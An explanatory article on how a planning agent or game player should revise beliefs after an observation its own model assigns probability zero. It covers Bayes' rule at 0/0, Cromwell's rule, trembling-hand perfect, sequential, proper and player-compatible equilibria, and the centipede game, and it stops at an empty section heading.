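# How an agent should respond to observations its own model deems impossible

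## What does it mean for an observation to be impossible under an agent's own model?

An agent that plans under uncertainty uses a model, which is a probability distribution over what can happen, including what it and other agents will do. The model assigns some events probability zero. If one of those events happens, the agent still has to form beliefs and choose an action, but Bayes' rule, the standard method of learning from evidence, doesn't determine what it should believe. Game theorists, statisticians and artificial intelligence researchers have all encountered this problem. In games, it matters even if the event never happens, because a player choosing a move has to consider how the others would respond, including those who were sure nobody would make it.

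A robot patrols a building. Its policy, the rule that fixes what it does in every situation it could face, is to turn left at every junction. Its model assumes that the robot follows this policy and that the motors, camera and map are reliable, so it assigns probability zero to the camera showing the right-hand corridor after the first junction. The robot goes through the junction, and the camera shows the right-hand corridor.

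Several things could have gone wrong. A motor may have slipped, so that a correct command to turn left produced a right turn. The camera may have misread a sign, in which case the robot is in the left-hand corridor after all. The map may have the two corridors swapped. Or the robot's description of its own policy may be wrong, because its program contains an exception that makes it turn right at this junction. Only this last error is in the robot's model of its own choices, and it puts every prediction the robot makes about its own behaviour in doubt.

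### Zero divided by zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation *h* after some evidence *e* as

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*h* and *e*) / P(*e*).

For the robot, *e* is the camera image of the right-hand corridor, and P(*e*) is zero. The probability that *h* and *e* are both true cannot exceed the probability of *e*, so the numerator is also zero, whichever explanation *h* stands for. The ratio is therefore 0/0 whether *h* is that the motor slipped or that a prankster picked the robot up and carried it.

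When Bayes' rule gives 0/0, it doesn't rule out any explanation. Multiplying both sides by P(*e*) turns the rule into P(*h* | *e*) × 0 = 0, which every number satisfies. The robot can be certain that the motor slipped, be certain that the map is wrong, or split its belief evenly between the two without breaking the rule. According to Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021), the only requirement left is the trivial one that the new beliefs assign probability 1 to the event the agent has just learned. *Inertial Updating* (2023) describes this lack of guidance as the best-known limitation of Bayesian updating.

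Economists have proposed formal rules for revising beliefs after an observation the agent's model deems impossible. For example, in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022), the agent works down a ranked list of fallback beliefs until it finds one that fits the observation. The original model does not contain this list, so it has to come from somewhere else.

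### Impossible moves in games

Game theorists encounter the same 0/0 because equilibria routinely give events probability zero. An equilibrium, in John Nash's basic sense, is a set of policies (game theorists usually say "strategies"), one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Once all players expect each other to follow the equilibrium, they assign probability zero to every move it leaves out.

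The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a simple example of an off-path situation, which is one that never arises if everyone follows the given policies. A monopolist earns $5 million a year. Another firm can stay out of the market and earn $1 million elsewhere, or it can enter. If it enters, the monopolist can start a price war, which leaves both firms with nothing, or share the market, which gives each $2 million. Both "enter, and share" and "stay out, and fight entry" are equilibria. In the second, entry is off-path, so the monopolist's plan to fight costs it nothing.

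The textbook rejects the second equilibrium because the threat is not credible. A monopolist facing an entrant would share the market and earn $2 million rather than carry out the threat and earn nothing. This argument depends on what the monopolist would do after a move to which its own model assigns probability zero. That is easy to determine here only because the monopolist should share the market whether the other firm entered by mistake or on purpose.

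Matters change when a player cannot see exactly what happened. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, uses a game about as small as such a game can be:

```
               Player 1
             /    |    \
          Out     L     R
           |      |     |
         (end)    x     y     Player 2 moves at x or y
                 / \   / \    but cannot tell which
                l   r l   r
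```

Player 1 can end the game at once by playing Out. If it plays L or R instead, player 2 has a turn, but learns only that player 1 did not play Out. The points *x* and *y* form player 2's information set, meaning that player 2 cannot tell them apart when it has to move. Player 2's better move is *l* after L and *r* after R.

Now suppose that both players expect Out. L and R each have probability zero, so player 2's turn does too, and the probability that player 1 chose L, given that player 2 has a turn, is 0/0. Player 2's best move depends entirely on that probability. If player 2 believes that player 1 chose R, *r* is the sensible choice, and the arrangement is an equilibrium under the usual definitions. But Milchtaich points out that a belief in L is arguably just as reasonable. That belief makes *l* the sensible choice, which may give player 1 a reason to abandon Out.

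Theorists usually get around this by specifying the off-path beliefs by hand as part of the solution. *Sequential Bayesian Learning with A Self-Interested Coordinator* (2023) explains that these beliefs are needed to show that a player's planned response is more than an empty threat. Milchtaich objects that they can be largely arbitrary. Even if an equilibrium is defended as a self-enforcing convention, players never reach the off-path points while the convention holds, so nothing in the course of play supports one belief there over another.

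### Four things that people call impossible

The robot's surprise is easy to confuse with some neighbouring cases.

A very improbable event raises no formal difficulty. If the robot's model gives a motor slip one chance in ten thousand, Bayes' rule works as usual.

A zero-probability event is one that the model can describe but gives probability exactly zero. The model does not always rule such an event out. Suppose player 1 picks a point on a line at random and player 2 sees the exact point. Every point had probability zero beforehand, but one of them had to be picked. Milchtaich observes that in games with a continuum of moves, a player can reach a zero-probability information set, and sometimes must, even though everyone has followed the plan. The model is not wrong in these cases. The puzzle arises when probability zero does rule the event out, as in a game with finitely many moves or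 at a junction with two corridors.

An unforeseen event is one the model cannot describe, so it gets no probability, not even zero. Piermont gives the example of a patient who knows of three possible diseases and assigns a probability of 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to B and C. The doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient had never assigned a probability to C2 or to "anything except C2", yet his old beliefs still constrain his new ones. The news is only about the variants of C, so A should remain twice as likely as B, and neither should become less likely than before. If he splits C's probability evenly between its variants and then rules out C2, he arrives at 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

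An unforeseen event can therefore be easier to deal with than a zero-probability one. The patient can extend old probabilities to the new distinction, while the robot had described its situation in advance and assigned it probability zero. This advantage disappears when the new information has no such connection to anything the agent had in mind. Piermont compares that case to a paradigm shift. Almost any change of belief is then permissible, except that anything that had probability zero must stay at zero.

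A logical impossibility is a contradiction, such as the robot being both in the corridor and not in it, so it can never be observed. An agent that seems to observe one can be sure it has misread something or reasoned badly. The line between logical and other kinds of impossibility is less clear when the agent is a program. If the robot's code is deterministic and returns "left" at this junction, then "this code returns 'right' here" is false in the same way as 2 + 2 = 5, though a robot that has not traced its code may not know that.

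### Nature, another player, or the agent itself

The source of the surprise also matters. The slipped motor, the misread sign and the wrong map come from what game theorists call nature, meaning everything that happens without anyone choosing it. Player 2's surprise comes from another player, who has aims and may have acted for a reason. The exception in the robot's program comes from the agent itself.

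An unexpected outcome can come from the agent's own error as well as from its environment. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that sometimes issue the wrong command, and distinguishes this from the more familiar case in which the robot issues the right command and the world carries it out badly. The robot has a table of its own error probabilities. In one illustration, it issues the action it intends with probability 0.9 and two other actions with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. It can therefore plan for wrong actions as an ordinary risk, but some errors still have probability zero. In an example where the robot assembles an arch from blocks, the paper assumes that it never errs when it chooses to do nothing. If it chose to do nothing and then found that it had moved a block, it would again face an observation that its model deems impossible.

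In standard game theory, an agent's own deviations cause few problems. Players usually remember all their own moves, so the same moves of its own lead to every point in a player's information set, and the relative odds of those points depend only on what the others did. A player that deviates therefore learns nothing about the others from its own deviation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops that separation. Its agents predict their own actions as well as what they will perceive, and they are uncertain about themselves as well as the world. The part of an agent's model that predicts its own actions is its self-model. Such an agent's actions are evidence about what others will do, especially agents produced by the same process. If identical robots patrol the other floors of a building, a robot that finds itself turning right has some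 reason to expect the others to turn right too.

### Why "never assign zero" does not settle it

Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, seems to remove the problem. The rule reserves probability zero for statements that are logically false and probability one for statements that are logically true. (Oliver Cromwell had begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.) When there are finitely many possible observations, an agent that follows the rule never divides zero by zero when updating.

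It does have to choose the slivers. Suppose the robot's designers give each of the four explanations a small probability, and suppose for simplicity that at most one of them is true and that any of them would certainly produce the image in the camera. Here are two ways to do it, with made-up numbers:

| Explanation | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
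|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor slipped | 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Camera misread | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Map wrong | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Own policy misdescribed | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 89% |

Both models give the surprise the same total probability, about 1 in 9,000. They agree on everything the robot expects to see at the junction, so no record of ordinary left turns would favour one over the other. After the surprise, a robot using one model is fairly sure that its motor slipped, while a robot using the other is fairly sure that it does not know its own program. Bayes' rule now gives an answer, but the answer depends on ratios between very small probabilities that the designers had little evidence to set and little reason to care about before the surprise. Cromwell's rule turns an undefined question into such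 a comparison, which is an improvement because people can at least argue about whether motors slip more often than programmers leave exceptions in code.

Stuart Armstrong, who works on the design of safe AI systems, imagined an agent that gives probability zero to the assassination of John F. Kennedy and never corrects this. If put in charge of security in Dallas beforehand, it would send the bodyguards home. Just after the shooting, it would dismiss the films as fakes, the witnesses as deluded and the body as a double's. As the evidence piled up, it would have to suppose a vast conspiracy.

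Then its behaviour would start returning to normal. A conspiracy that has faked everything so well will presumably continue, so the agent comes to expect each new document to support the official story. Eventually a perfect conspiracy seems less likely to it than a freak accident, in which the shots missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. The agent settles on this explanation, a miracle that happened once and left no trace. It still denies the assassination, but its forecasts of what it will see next are now almost the same as anyone else's.

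This agent never has to divide zero by zero, because it assigns probability zero to a hidden fact and not to an observation. Every film and every witness had some positive probability under some other story, so Bayes' rule still applies and moves the agent towards the permitted story whose predictions best match those of the forbidden one. The agent can therefore recover only if the world is messy enough to allow such a story, and its recovery comes too late to help the bodyguards. The recovery also depends on the zero covering a single past event. A robot certain that it always turns left would need a new far-fetched explanation every time it turned right, and it would still wrongly predict a left turn at the next junction.

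The robot in the corridor is in a worse position than Armstrong's agent, because its model gave zero probability to the very thing it has observed. Much of the economic theory about agents with wrong models leaves this case out. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), for example, assumes that at least one of an agent's candidate models gives positive probability to every observation that could occur, which expressly excludes an agent whose candidate models all rule out something that happens.

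### Two answers

An agent can treat an impossible observation as a tremble, a small-probability error in carrying out a choice, and leave its model of the chooser unchanged. The term comes from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who based a definition of equilibrium on it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) applies the idea to two robots, where the possibility that the second one errs is enough to determine what the first one should do.

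The other response is to call the surprise a model fault, meaning that it shows the model is wrong. Economists use a related term, misspecification, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains as the possibility that the truth lies outside the agent's set of candidate models. Misspecification is the broader idea, because a model can be badly wrong and still give every observation positive probability.

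Both answers change the model. A model that gave the right-hand corridor a probability of exactly zero also ruled out slips into it, so an agent that explains the observation as a tremble has to add them. It can still keep its account of what the chooser was trying to do, and therefore its forecast of what the chooser will do next. The slipped motor is a tremble, while the wrong map and the misdescribed policy are model faults. A single misreading by the camera is closer to a tremble, although the error is in perception rather than in carrying out a choice.

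The two answers can recommend different actions. In the game with Out, L and R, if player 2 suspects a tremble, it asks whether L or R is the more likely slip. If it suspects a model fault, it asks what a player 1 who did not want Out would want instead, and the other move may then seem more likely. In one version of Milchtaich's game, Out is better for player 1 than L or R whatever player 2 does. If player 1 doesn't choose Out, player 2 cannot suppose both that player 1 chose well and that the model is right about what player 1 wants.

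Suppose the robot's next junction has a staircase on the right. If the motor slipped, the chance of another right turn may be as small as before, and the robot should turn round and continue its patrol. If its program contains exceptions it does not know about, it should stop before the junction and have someone check the code.

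## How does trembling-hand equilibrium treat moves that should never occur?

A player scores a plan by its expected payoff, which gives no weight to events that the player is sure will not happen. This is why the monopolist in the market-entry example could plan a price war without lowering its expected payoff. Nash equilibrium does not restrict off-path behaviour, so it allows such empty threats.

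Selten first tried to close this gap in 1965, with what game theorists now call subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires the players' policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is any part of the game that would be a complete game by itself. The part after entry is a subgame in which only the monopolist has a choice. The monopolist does better by sharing than by fighting, so its threat to fight does not meet the requirement.

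In *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, van Damme (1991) shows that a small change to a game of this kind lets an empty threat pass the subgame test. In the changed game, the entrant has two ways of entering, with identical payoffs, and the monopolist cannot see which one it used. Sharing is still better for the monopolist in both cases. But because the monopolist cannot tell the two points apart, neither starts a subgame. The test therefore has no subgame after entry to examine and does not rule out the threat.

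Selten returned to the problem in a 1975 article, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He decided he had called his earlier concept "perfect" too soon, so he renamed it "subgame perfect" and gave the old name to a stricter definition, now known as trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

### Making every move possible

Selten got rid of unreached information sets by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) formally sets out the four steps of his construction.

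1. At each information set, the player who has to move suffers a lapse with some small probability ε. This probability does not depend on what the player meant to do.

2. During a lapse, an unspecified psychological mechanism picks the action. It picks each available action *c* with some positive probability σ(*c*). A player that intends to choose *c* with probability *s*(*c*) therefore actually chooses it with probability

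   (1 − ε) × *s*(*c*) + ε × σ(*c*).

Lapses are independent across players and across different moves by the same player. The original game with these lapses added is called the perturbed game. Each player's strategy in it is totally mixed, meaning that every action has positive probability. Play can therefore reach every information set, so applying Bayes' rule never requires dividing by zero.

3. The players' intentions form an equilibrium of the perturbed game if, at every information set, the player there could not gain by intending something else, given all the lapses.

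4. The lapses shrink to zero. Take a sequence of perturbed games with smaller and smaller lapse probabilities, and an equilibrium of each. If these equilibria converge on some set of policies, that limit is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game.

Selten proved that at least one exists in every finite game whose players remember what they have known and done.

In the market-entry game, suppose the other firm means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The monopolist then expects (1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 0 million dollars from planning to fight and (1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 2 million from planning to share. Sharing is better by 2ε million dollars, which is positive in every perturbed game however small ε is, so no sequence of these games' equilibria can converge to the threat to fight. The same argument works when the entrant has two hidden ways of entering, because sharing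 is better after both.

The monopolist does not need to know which slip let the entrant in, because its best reply is the same for every slip. In other games, the best reply can depend on which slip occurred, so the player has to take that into account.

### Which slip was it?

The game with Out, L and R has this feature. Suppose both players get a payoff of 2 if player 1 plays Out. If player 1 enters by playing L or R, player 2 tries to match that move without seeing it. Both players then get 1 if their moves match and 0 if they don't. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

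| | Player 2 plans *l* | Player 2 plans *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| L | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can never earn more than 1 by entering, so it should stay out whatever player 2 plans. Since player 2 then never moves, Out with *l* and Out with *r* are both Nash equilibria.

Now add the trembles. Player 1 intends Out, but slips to L with probability ε and to R with probability ε². If player 2 finds that it has a move, Bayes' rule gives

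P(L | entry) = ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε),

which tends to 1 as ε shrinks. Player 2's best reply is *l* all the way along the sequence, so Out with *l* is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. If the sizes are the other way round, with ε² on L and ε on R, the same calculation gives ε / (1 + ε), which tends to 0. Player 2's best reply is then *r*, and Out with *r* is trembling-hand perfect too.

| Chance of a slip to L | Chance of a slip to R | Belief in L after entry | Best reply |
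|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | *l* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | *l* |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% | either |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% | *r* |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | *r* |

Player 2's belief in L can also take any value strictly between 0 and 1. If slips to R are always *k* times as likely as slips to L, that belief is 1/(1 + *k*) in every perturbed game and therefore in the limit, and *k* can be any positive number.

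The general formula shows where the belief comes from. Player 1 intends Out, so it plays L with probability ε × σ(L) and R with probability ε × σ(R). When player 2 applies Bayes' rule, ε cancels:

P(L | entry) = σ(L) / (σ(L) + σ(R)).

Player 2's belief after player 1 has a lapse depends only on the ratio of the two slips' probabilities, not on how often lapses occur. Selten left unspecified the psychological mechanism that determines this ratio. The robot's designers faced the same difficulty when choosing small probabilities for their four explanations.

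Under Selten's definition, a policy passes if at least one sequence of trembles supports it, whatever ratio of slips to L and R that sequence assumes. If every sequence had to support it, no reply would pass in this game, because *l* fails when slips to R are likelier, *r* fails when slips to L are likelier, and a random mixture of the two fails in both cases. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed evaluating sets of equilibria instead of single ones. On their view, as van Damme reports it, a theory of rational play need not specify what players do in situations that will not arise if everyone follows it. In this game, their approach has player 1 stay out and leaves player 2's reply open. This is reasonable as a prediction, but player 2 cannot use it to choose a reply after seeing player 1 enter.

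### Turning trembles into beliefs

Selten's definition leaves player 2's belief about L and R implicit. David Kreps and Robert Wilson made it explicit in 1982 with sequential equilibrium, which consists of the players' policies *s* and a system of beliefs μ. For every information set, μ assigns a probability to each point where the player might be. The pair must meet two conditions.

The first is sequential rationality. At every information set, including those that play should never reach, the player's policy must maximise expected payoff, given the beliefs μ and assuming the others follow *s* from then on. In the worked game, player 2 may plan *l* if it assigns L a probability of at least 1/2, and *r* if that probability is at most 1/2.

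The second condition, consistency, restricts the beliefs themselves. There must be a sequence of totally mixed strategies *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on that converges to *s*, such that for every point *x* in every information set *h*

μ(*x*) = lim P*ₖ*(*x*) / P*ₖ*(*h*),

where P*ₖ* is the probability of getting there when the players use *sₖ*. At information sets that play is expected to reach, this is just Bayes' rule. At the others, it replaces 0/0 with the limit of a ratio between two positive numbers that are both shrinking to zero, much as calculus does when it defines a slope.

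In the worked game, consistency rules out no beliefs, because every belief from 0 to 1 is the limit of some sequence of trembles. It has more effect when several players observe the same surprise. Suppose a third player also sees only that player 1 entered, and must bet on L or R. Player 2 cannot be sure of L while player 3 is sure of R, because both beliefs must come from the same sequence of trembles. Van Damme describes this as a common theory of deviations. Some weaker concepts, usually called perfect Bayesian equilibrium, let players with the same information explain a deviation differently.

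Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is also sequential, but some sequential equilibria are not trembling-hand perfect, because Selten requires a policy to be a best reply while the trembles are still present and Kreps and Wilson require this only in the limit as the trembles vanish. Suppose Out gives player 1 a payoff of exactly 1. If player 2 plans *l*, L also gives 1, so playing L is sequentially rational. It is not trembling-hand perfect, because any chance that player 2 slips to *r* makes L worth slightly less than Out. Such cases depend on exact ties. If Out gave 0.99 or 1.01, the two definitions would agree about L, and van Damme reports that they give the same equilibria for almost all payoffs.

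Kreps and Wilson had doubts about consistency. They motivated it by supposing that a player who reaches a surprising information set looks for another hypothesis about how the game has been played, one that gives its observation positive probability, and applies Bayes' rule to that hypothesis. This explanation does not involve slips. They thought consistent beliefs could always be explained this way, but Kreps and Garey Ramey found a counterexample in 1987.

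Van Damme does not think much is lost, because he finds the story unconvincing. He argues that a rational player should have considered every contingency before the game began, and so should have nothing to reassess. He also finds it odd that player 2, having concluded that the others were following different policies, would keep choosing the best reply to the original ones. The second point is good, but it could equally be a reason to stop trusting the original policies. With a consistent belief in L, player 2 has an explanation for how player 1 came to enter but does not change its forecast of player 1's later moves.

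### Should costlier errors be rarer?

Consistency turns ratios into beliefs, but it does not determine which ratios are reasonable. John Harsanyi and Selten later considered equally likely trembles. In the worked game, player 2 then assigns L a probability of exactly 1/2 and is indifferent between *l* and *r*.

Myerson, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), used payoffs to restrict the ratios between the probabilities of different mistakes. He reasoned that players try harder to avoid mistakes that reduce their payoffs more, so these should be rarer. For a small number ε, a totally mixed set of strategies is ε-proper if, whenever one action would earn a player less than another, the player takes the worse action at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε goes to zero. Myerson showed that every proper equilibrium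 is trembling-hand perfect and that at least one always exists.

A game that van Damme uses shows what this achieves. With the labels changed to match the worked game, and one of his payoffs set to 2, it looks like this:

| | Player 2 plans *l* | Player 2 plans *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| L | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| R | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Player 1 would like to play L and have player 2 answer *l*, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3. But the equilibrium in which player 1 plays Out and player 2 would answer entry with *r* is also trembling-hand perfect. If player 1 is more likely to play R by mistake than L, player 2's best reply to entry is *r*, and player 1 does better staying out than facing *r*.

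R always earns player 1 nothing, so player 1 would never choose it. Without R, player 2 would know that any entry was L and would answer *l*, so the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium would be L with *l*. Adding R makes staying out a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium too. Myerson's rule prevents this. L earns player 1 more than R whatever player 2 does, so slips to R must be far rarer than slips to L. Player 2 then takes any entry to be L and answers *l*, so player 1 enters.

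Myerson's rule helps much less in the original worked game, because how much player 1 loses by a slip there depends on how player 2 would respond. Suppose that player 2 plans *l* and slips to *r* one time in a hundred. L would then earn player 1 an average of 0.99 and R would earn it 0.01. Both are mistakes, since Out earns 2, but R is the worse one. Under the rule, slips to R are therefore at most ε times as common as slips to L, so player 2's belief in L is at least 1/(1 + ε), which makes *l* its best reply. The same reasoning, with the labels exchanged, supports *r* and a belief in R.

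Properness does exclude most of the random plans. Suppose that player 2 planned to play *l* 70% of the time. L would then be the less harmful mistake, so after an entry player 2 would be nearly certain of L and would no longer want to randomise. Only a 50–50 mixture survives. There are therefore three proper equilibria, whereas Selten's definition allowed every mixture of *l* and *r*.

A milder version of Myerson's rule would give the same two answers, because player 2 can justify *l* as long as slips to L are somewhat more common than slips to R. No other rule based on the payoffs could settle the choice between *l* and *r* either, because swapping L with R and *l* with *r* leaves the payoff table unchanged. Any good reason for player 2 to favour one of them must come from outside the game, for example from knowing that the button for L is next to the button for Out.

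### Trembles as experiments

Myerson's rule compares only different errors by the same player, while Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, compare the trembles of different players. They also treat trembles as deliberate moves rather than errors, made by players who are still learning how others behave and want to find out what those moves lead to.

One of their examples has a restaurant, a food critic and an ordinary diner. The restaurant chooses high-quality or low-quality ingredients while each customer decides whether to visit or stay home, which is worth 0. Low quality earns the restaurant 2 per customer and high quality earns it 1. If the critic comes, her review adds 2.5 to the restaurant's payoff for high quality and subtracts 2.5 for low quality. A low-quality meal is worth less than −1 to a customer and a high-quality one more than 0.5. The critic gets an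 extra 1 for writing her review, and each customer loses 0.5 if both come.

In one equilibrium, both customers stay at home and the restaurant plans to use low-quality ingredients. A visit then has zero probability, and the restaurant's plan depends on who it thinks the visitor would be. If only the diner visits, low quality is better (2 versus 1). If only the critic visits, high quality is better (3.5 versus −0.5). This equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect and even proper, because both definitions allow the restaurant to believe that an unexpected visitor is almost certainly the diner.

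Fudenberg and He argue that this belief ranks the customers in the wrong order, since the critic has more reason to visit than the diner. Even in a crowded restaurant, she gets 0.5 more than the diner would get from the same food in an empty one. So whenever visiting is at least as good as staying at home for the diner, it is strictly better for the critic.

In general, player *i* is more compatible with an action *a* than player *j* is with an action *b* if *a* is strictly optimal for *i* whenever *b* is optimal for *j* and the remaining players behave the same way in both cases. A player-compatible equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games in which *i* trembles to *a* at least as often as *j* trembles to *b*. The critic must therefore tremble to visiting the restaurant at least as often as the diner does. The restaurant prefers good ingredients whenever the critic's visits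 are more than a quarter as common as the diner's, so it has to use them, and the customers have a reason to come.

To justify this restriction, Fudenberg and He model the learning explicitly. Each agent keeps one role, such as critic or diner, for a lifetime of random length. In every round it plays against others whose overall pattern of behaviour is fixed but unknown to it, and afterwards it observes only its own payoff. An agent that stays at home learns nothing about the restaurant, so going once or twice may be worth it even if the agent expects a bad meal, and the critic gives up less than the diner by trying.

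Their main learning result is that if *i* is more compatible with *a* than *j* is with *b*, agents in role *i* use *a* more often over their lifetimes than agents in role *j* use *b*. They prove this for agents that plan their experiments optimally and, under an extra condition on payoffs, for agents that follow a simpler rule from machine learning, which rates each option by an optimistic estimate of what it might pay. Deliberate exploration of this sort is also standard in training artificial agents.

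The result requires the two roles to face comparable learning problems, with equally patient agents that start from the same beliefs about third parties. Each player must also move at most once in any course of play. Finally, trying an action must reveal everything that matters for that action's payoff and nothing about the payoff from any other action.

The last condition excludes some simple games. Suppose three players in turn can either end the game or pass, so player 2 moves only if player 1 passes. If player 1 passes only as an occasional experiment, player 2 may move too rarely for its own experiments to be worthwhile. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 2006 that even a very patient player 2 may then never learn the best reply to player 3, and that play can settle on an outcome that is not trembling-hand perfect. In Selten's perturbed games, a player chooses well at any information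 set reached with positive probability, but a player that learns from experience must reach it often enough to make experimenting worthwhile.

The experimental account also fails to settle the game with Out, L and R. Entering gives player 1 at most 1 and staying out gives it 2, so it has nothing to gain from finding out how player 2 would respond. Fudenberg and He set such actions aside because a learner would never try them, even as an experiment. Lowering the payoff from Out could make entry worth trying, but the ranking still wouldn't help. In an earlier version of their paper, Fudenberg and He prove that it never applies when a game has only two players, so every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of such a game is also player-compatible. Player compatibility can help the restaurant guess which of two customers has come in, but player 2 already knows that player 1 entered and wants to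 know which move it made.

### A limiting device

In Selten's version, trembles are independent, so a player that has just made an absurd move is no more likely than before to make another. Each of a player's information sets can therefore be treated as if a separate agent were in charge of it, with the same payoffs as the original player but no control over what the other agents do. According to van Damme, an observer reasoning on this assumption has to conclude that the player had a sudden stroke of irrationality but will come to its senses before its next move and carry on with its plan. Critics have attacked the independence assumption in particular. Selten's version also requires players to guard against their own future slips as well as other players', a requirement that van Damme's variant, quasi-perfect equilibrium, removes.

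The theory also gives the observer no reason to ask what the player was trying to do. This matters little in the original game, where entering cannot be a good idea for player 1, but it matters more in the version where L can give player 1 a payoff of 3. There, a player 2 that sees player 1 give up a guaranteed 2 might well conclude that player 1 was hoping for 3 and played L. Selten's definition allows that conclusion, but it also allows player 2 to treat the entry as a meaningless slip to R.

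Selten argued, in a passage that van Damme quotes, that equilibrium in games with several moves makes satisfactory sense only if mistakes remain possible. He accepted that absolutely rational players would make none, but argued that a theorist can keep mistakes possible by adopting a point of view that "looks at complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality". He did not present any of this as a description of how people make mistakes.

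Selten and Ulrike Leopold explained in 1982 why something like trembles is necessary. To check that an action is optimal, a player has to consider what would happen if somebody took an action that was not. Rational players never do this, so the player is reasoning about a counterfactual. Philosophers such as David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had proposed evaluating counterfactuals by looking at the most similar world in which the supposition is true. A perturbed game, in which players make mistakes with very small probability, serves as that world. It can be as close to the original game as one likes, and the unexpected move sometimes happens in it.

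The slips need not be interpreted as mistakes. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) approximates equilibria using nearby games with slightly different payoffs and a small chance that a player is a "behavioral type". For almost all payoffs, the resulting equilibria are the same as those selected by Selten's definition when it is applied to the payoff table rather than to the individual moves.

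Selten's defence is convincing about the size of the trembles. Nobody has to believe that player 1 makes mistakes at any particular rate, because the rate goes to zero in the theory and player 2's belief does not depend on it. But the ratio of the probabilities of slipping to L and to R need not disappear in the limit, and player 2 cannot choose between *l* and *r* without it. To defend a particular ratio, a theorist has to say something about how player 1 makes mistakes, which is the psychology Selten left out.

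## When is an unexpected move evidence that the model of the player is wrong?

Selten's assumption that trembles are independent matters most when an observer must reply to an unexpected move and the player who made it will then move again. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) introduced the best-known example, now called the centipede game.

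Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses a version in which Ann and Bob take turns. The player whose turn it is can go down, which ends the game, or across, which gives the other player a turn. With six moves, the payoffs are:

| Game ends at | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 (Ann goes down) | 2 | 1 |
| Move 2 (Bob goes down) | 1 | 4 |
| Move 3 (Ann goes down) | 4 | 3 |
| Move 4 (Bob goes down) | 3 | 6 |
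| Move 5 (Ann goes down) | 6 | 5 |
| Move 6 (Bob goes down) | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody goes down | 8 | 7 |

At any move before the last, a player who goes across loses 1 if the other player then goes down, but gains at least 2 if the other player also goes across and the first player then goes down.

Backward induction solves the game from its last move to its first. At move 6, Bob goes down to get 8 instead of 7. At move 5, Ann expects this and goes down to get 6 instead of 5. The same comparison applies at moves 4, 3 and 2, so Ann goes down at move 1. She gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although each would have got at least 7 if both had always gone across.

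### A forecast about someone who has already deviated

Suppose Ann goes across at move 1. Bob must now predict what she will do at move 3. By backward induction, he should go down at move 2, because a rational Ann would go down at move 3. But by the same argument, a rational Ann would have gone down at move 1.

Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, trace the problem to the assumption that Bob is certain at move 2 that Ann is rational, even though the argument relies on that same certainty to conclude that he will never have a turn.

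If Bob gives up the assumption, his best move may change. Going down gives him 4. Going across gives him 3 if Ann then stops and at least 6 if she doesn't. He should therefore go across if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she will go across again. If Ann expects Bob to react like this, she has a good reason to go across at move 1.

Several critics raised this problem in the late 1980s. Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies once someone had left the predicted path. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden objected to the assumption that players will believe in each other's rationality in later rounds whatever happens in earlier ones. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) replies that the players need only lack the belief that they will be irrational later. That may be enough before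 the game starts, but after watching Ann go across, Bob could well have acquired that belief.

In *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), Cristina Bicchieri argued that backward induction does not need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. To go down at move 5, Ann only has to know that Bob will be rational at move 6. To go down at move 4, Bob has to know that Ann is rational and that she knows he will be rational at move 6. Each earlier move adds one more layer of knowledge, and a six-move game needs only a few. If the layers stop there, Bob can explain an unexpected move by supposing that Ann knew less about him than he had thought, an explanation that common knowledge would rule out.

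Philip Reny argued that common belief in rationality is impossible once Ann has gone across at move 1. If it were possible, working backwards from move 6 would still imply that Bob goes down at move 2, and Ann would expect that. But she learned nothing about Bob by making her own move, so she must have expected it before move 1 as well. In that case, she could foresee that going across would leave her 1 worse off, so she was not rational.

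### Aumann and Stalnaker

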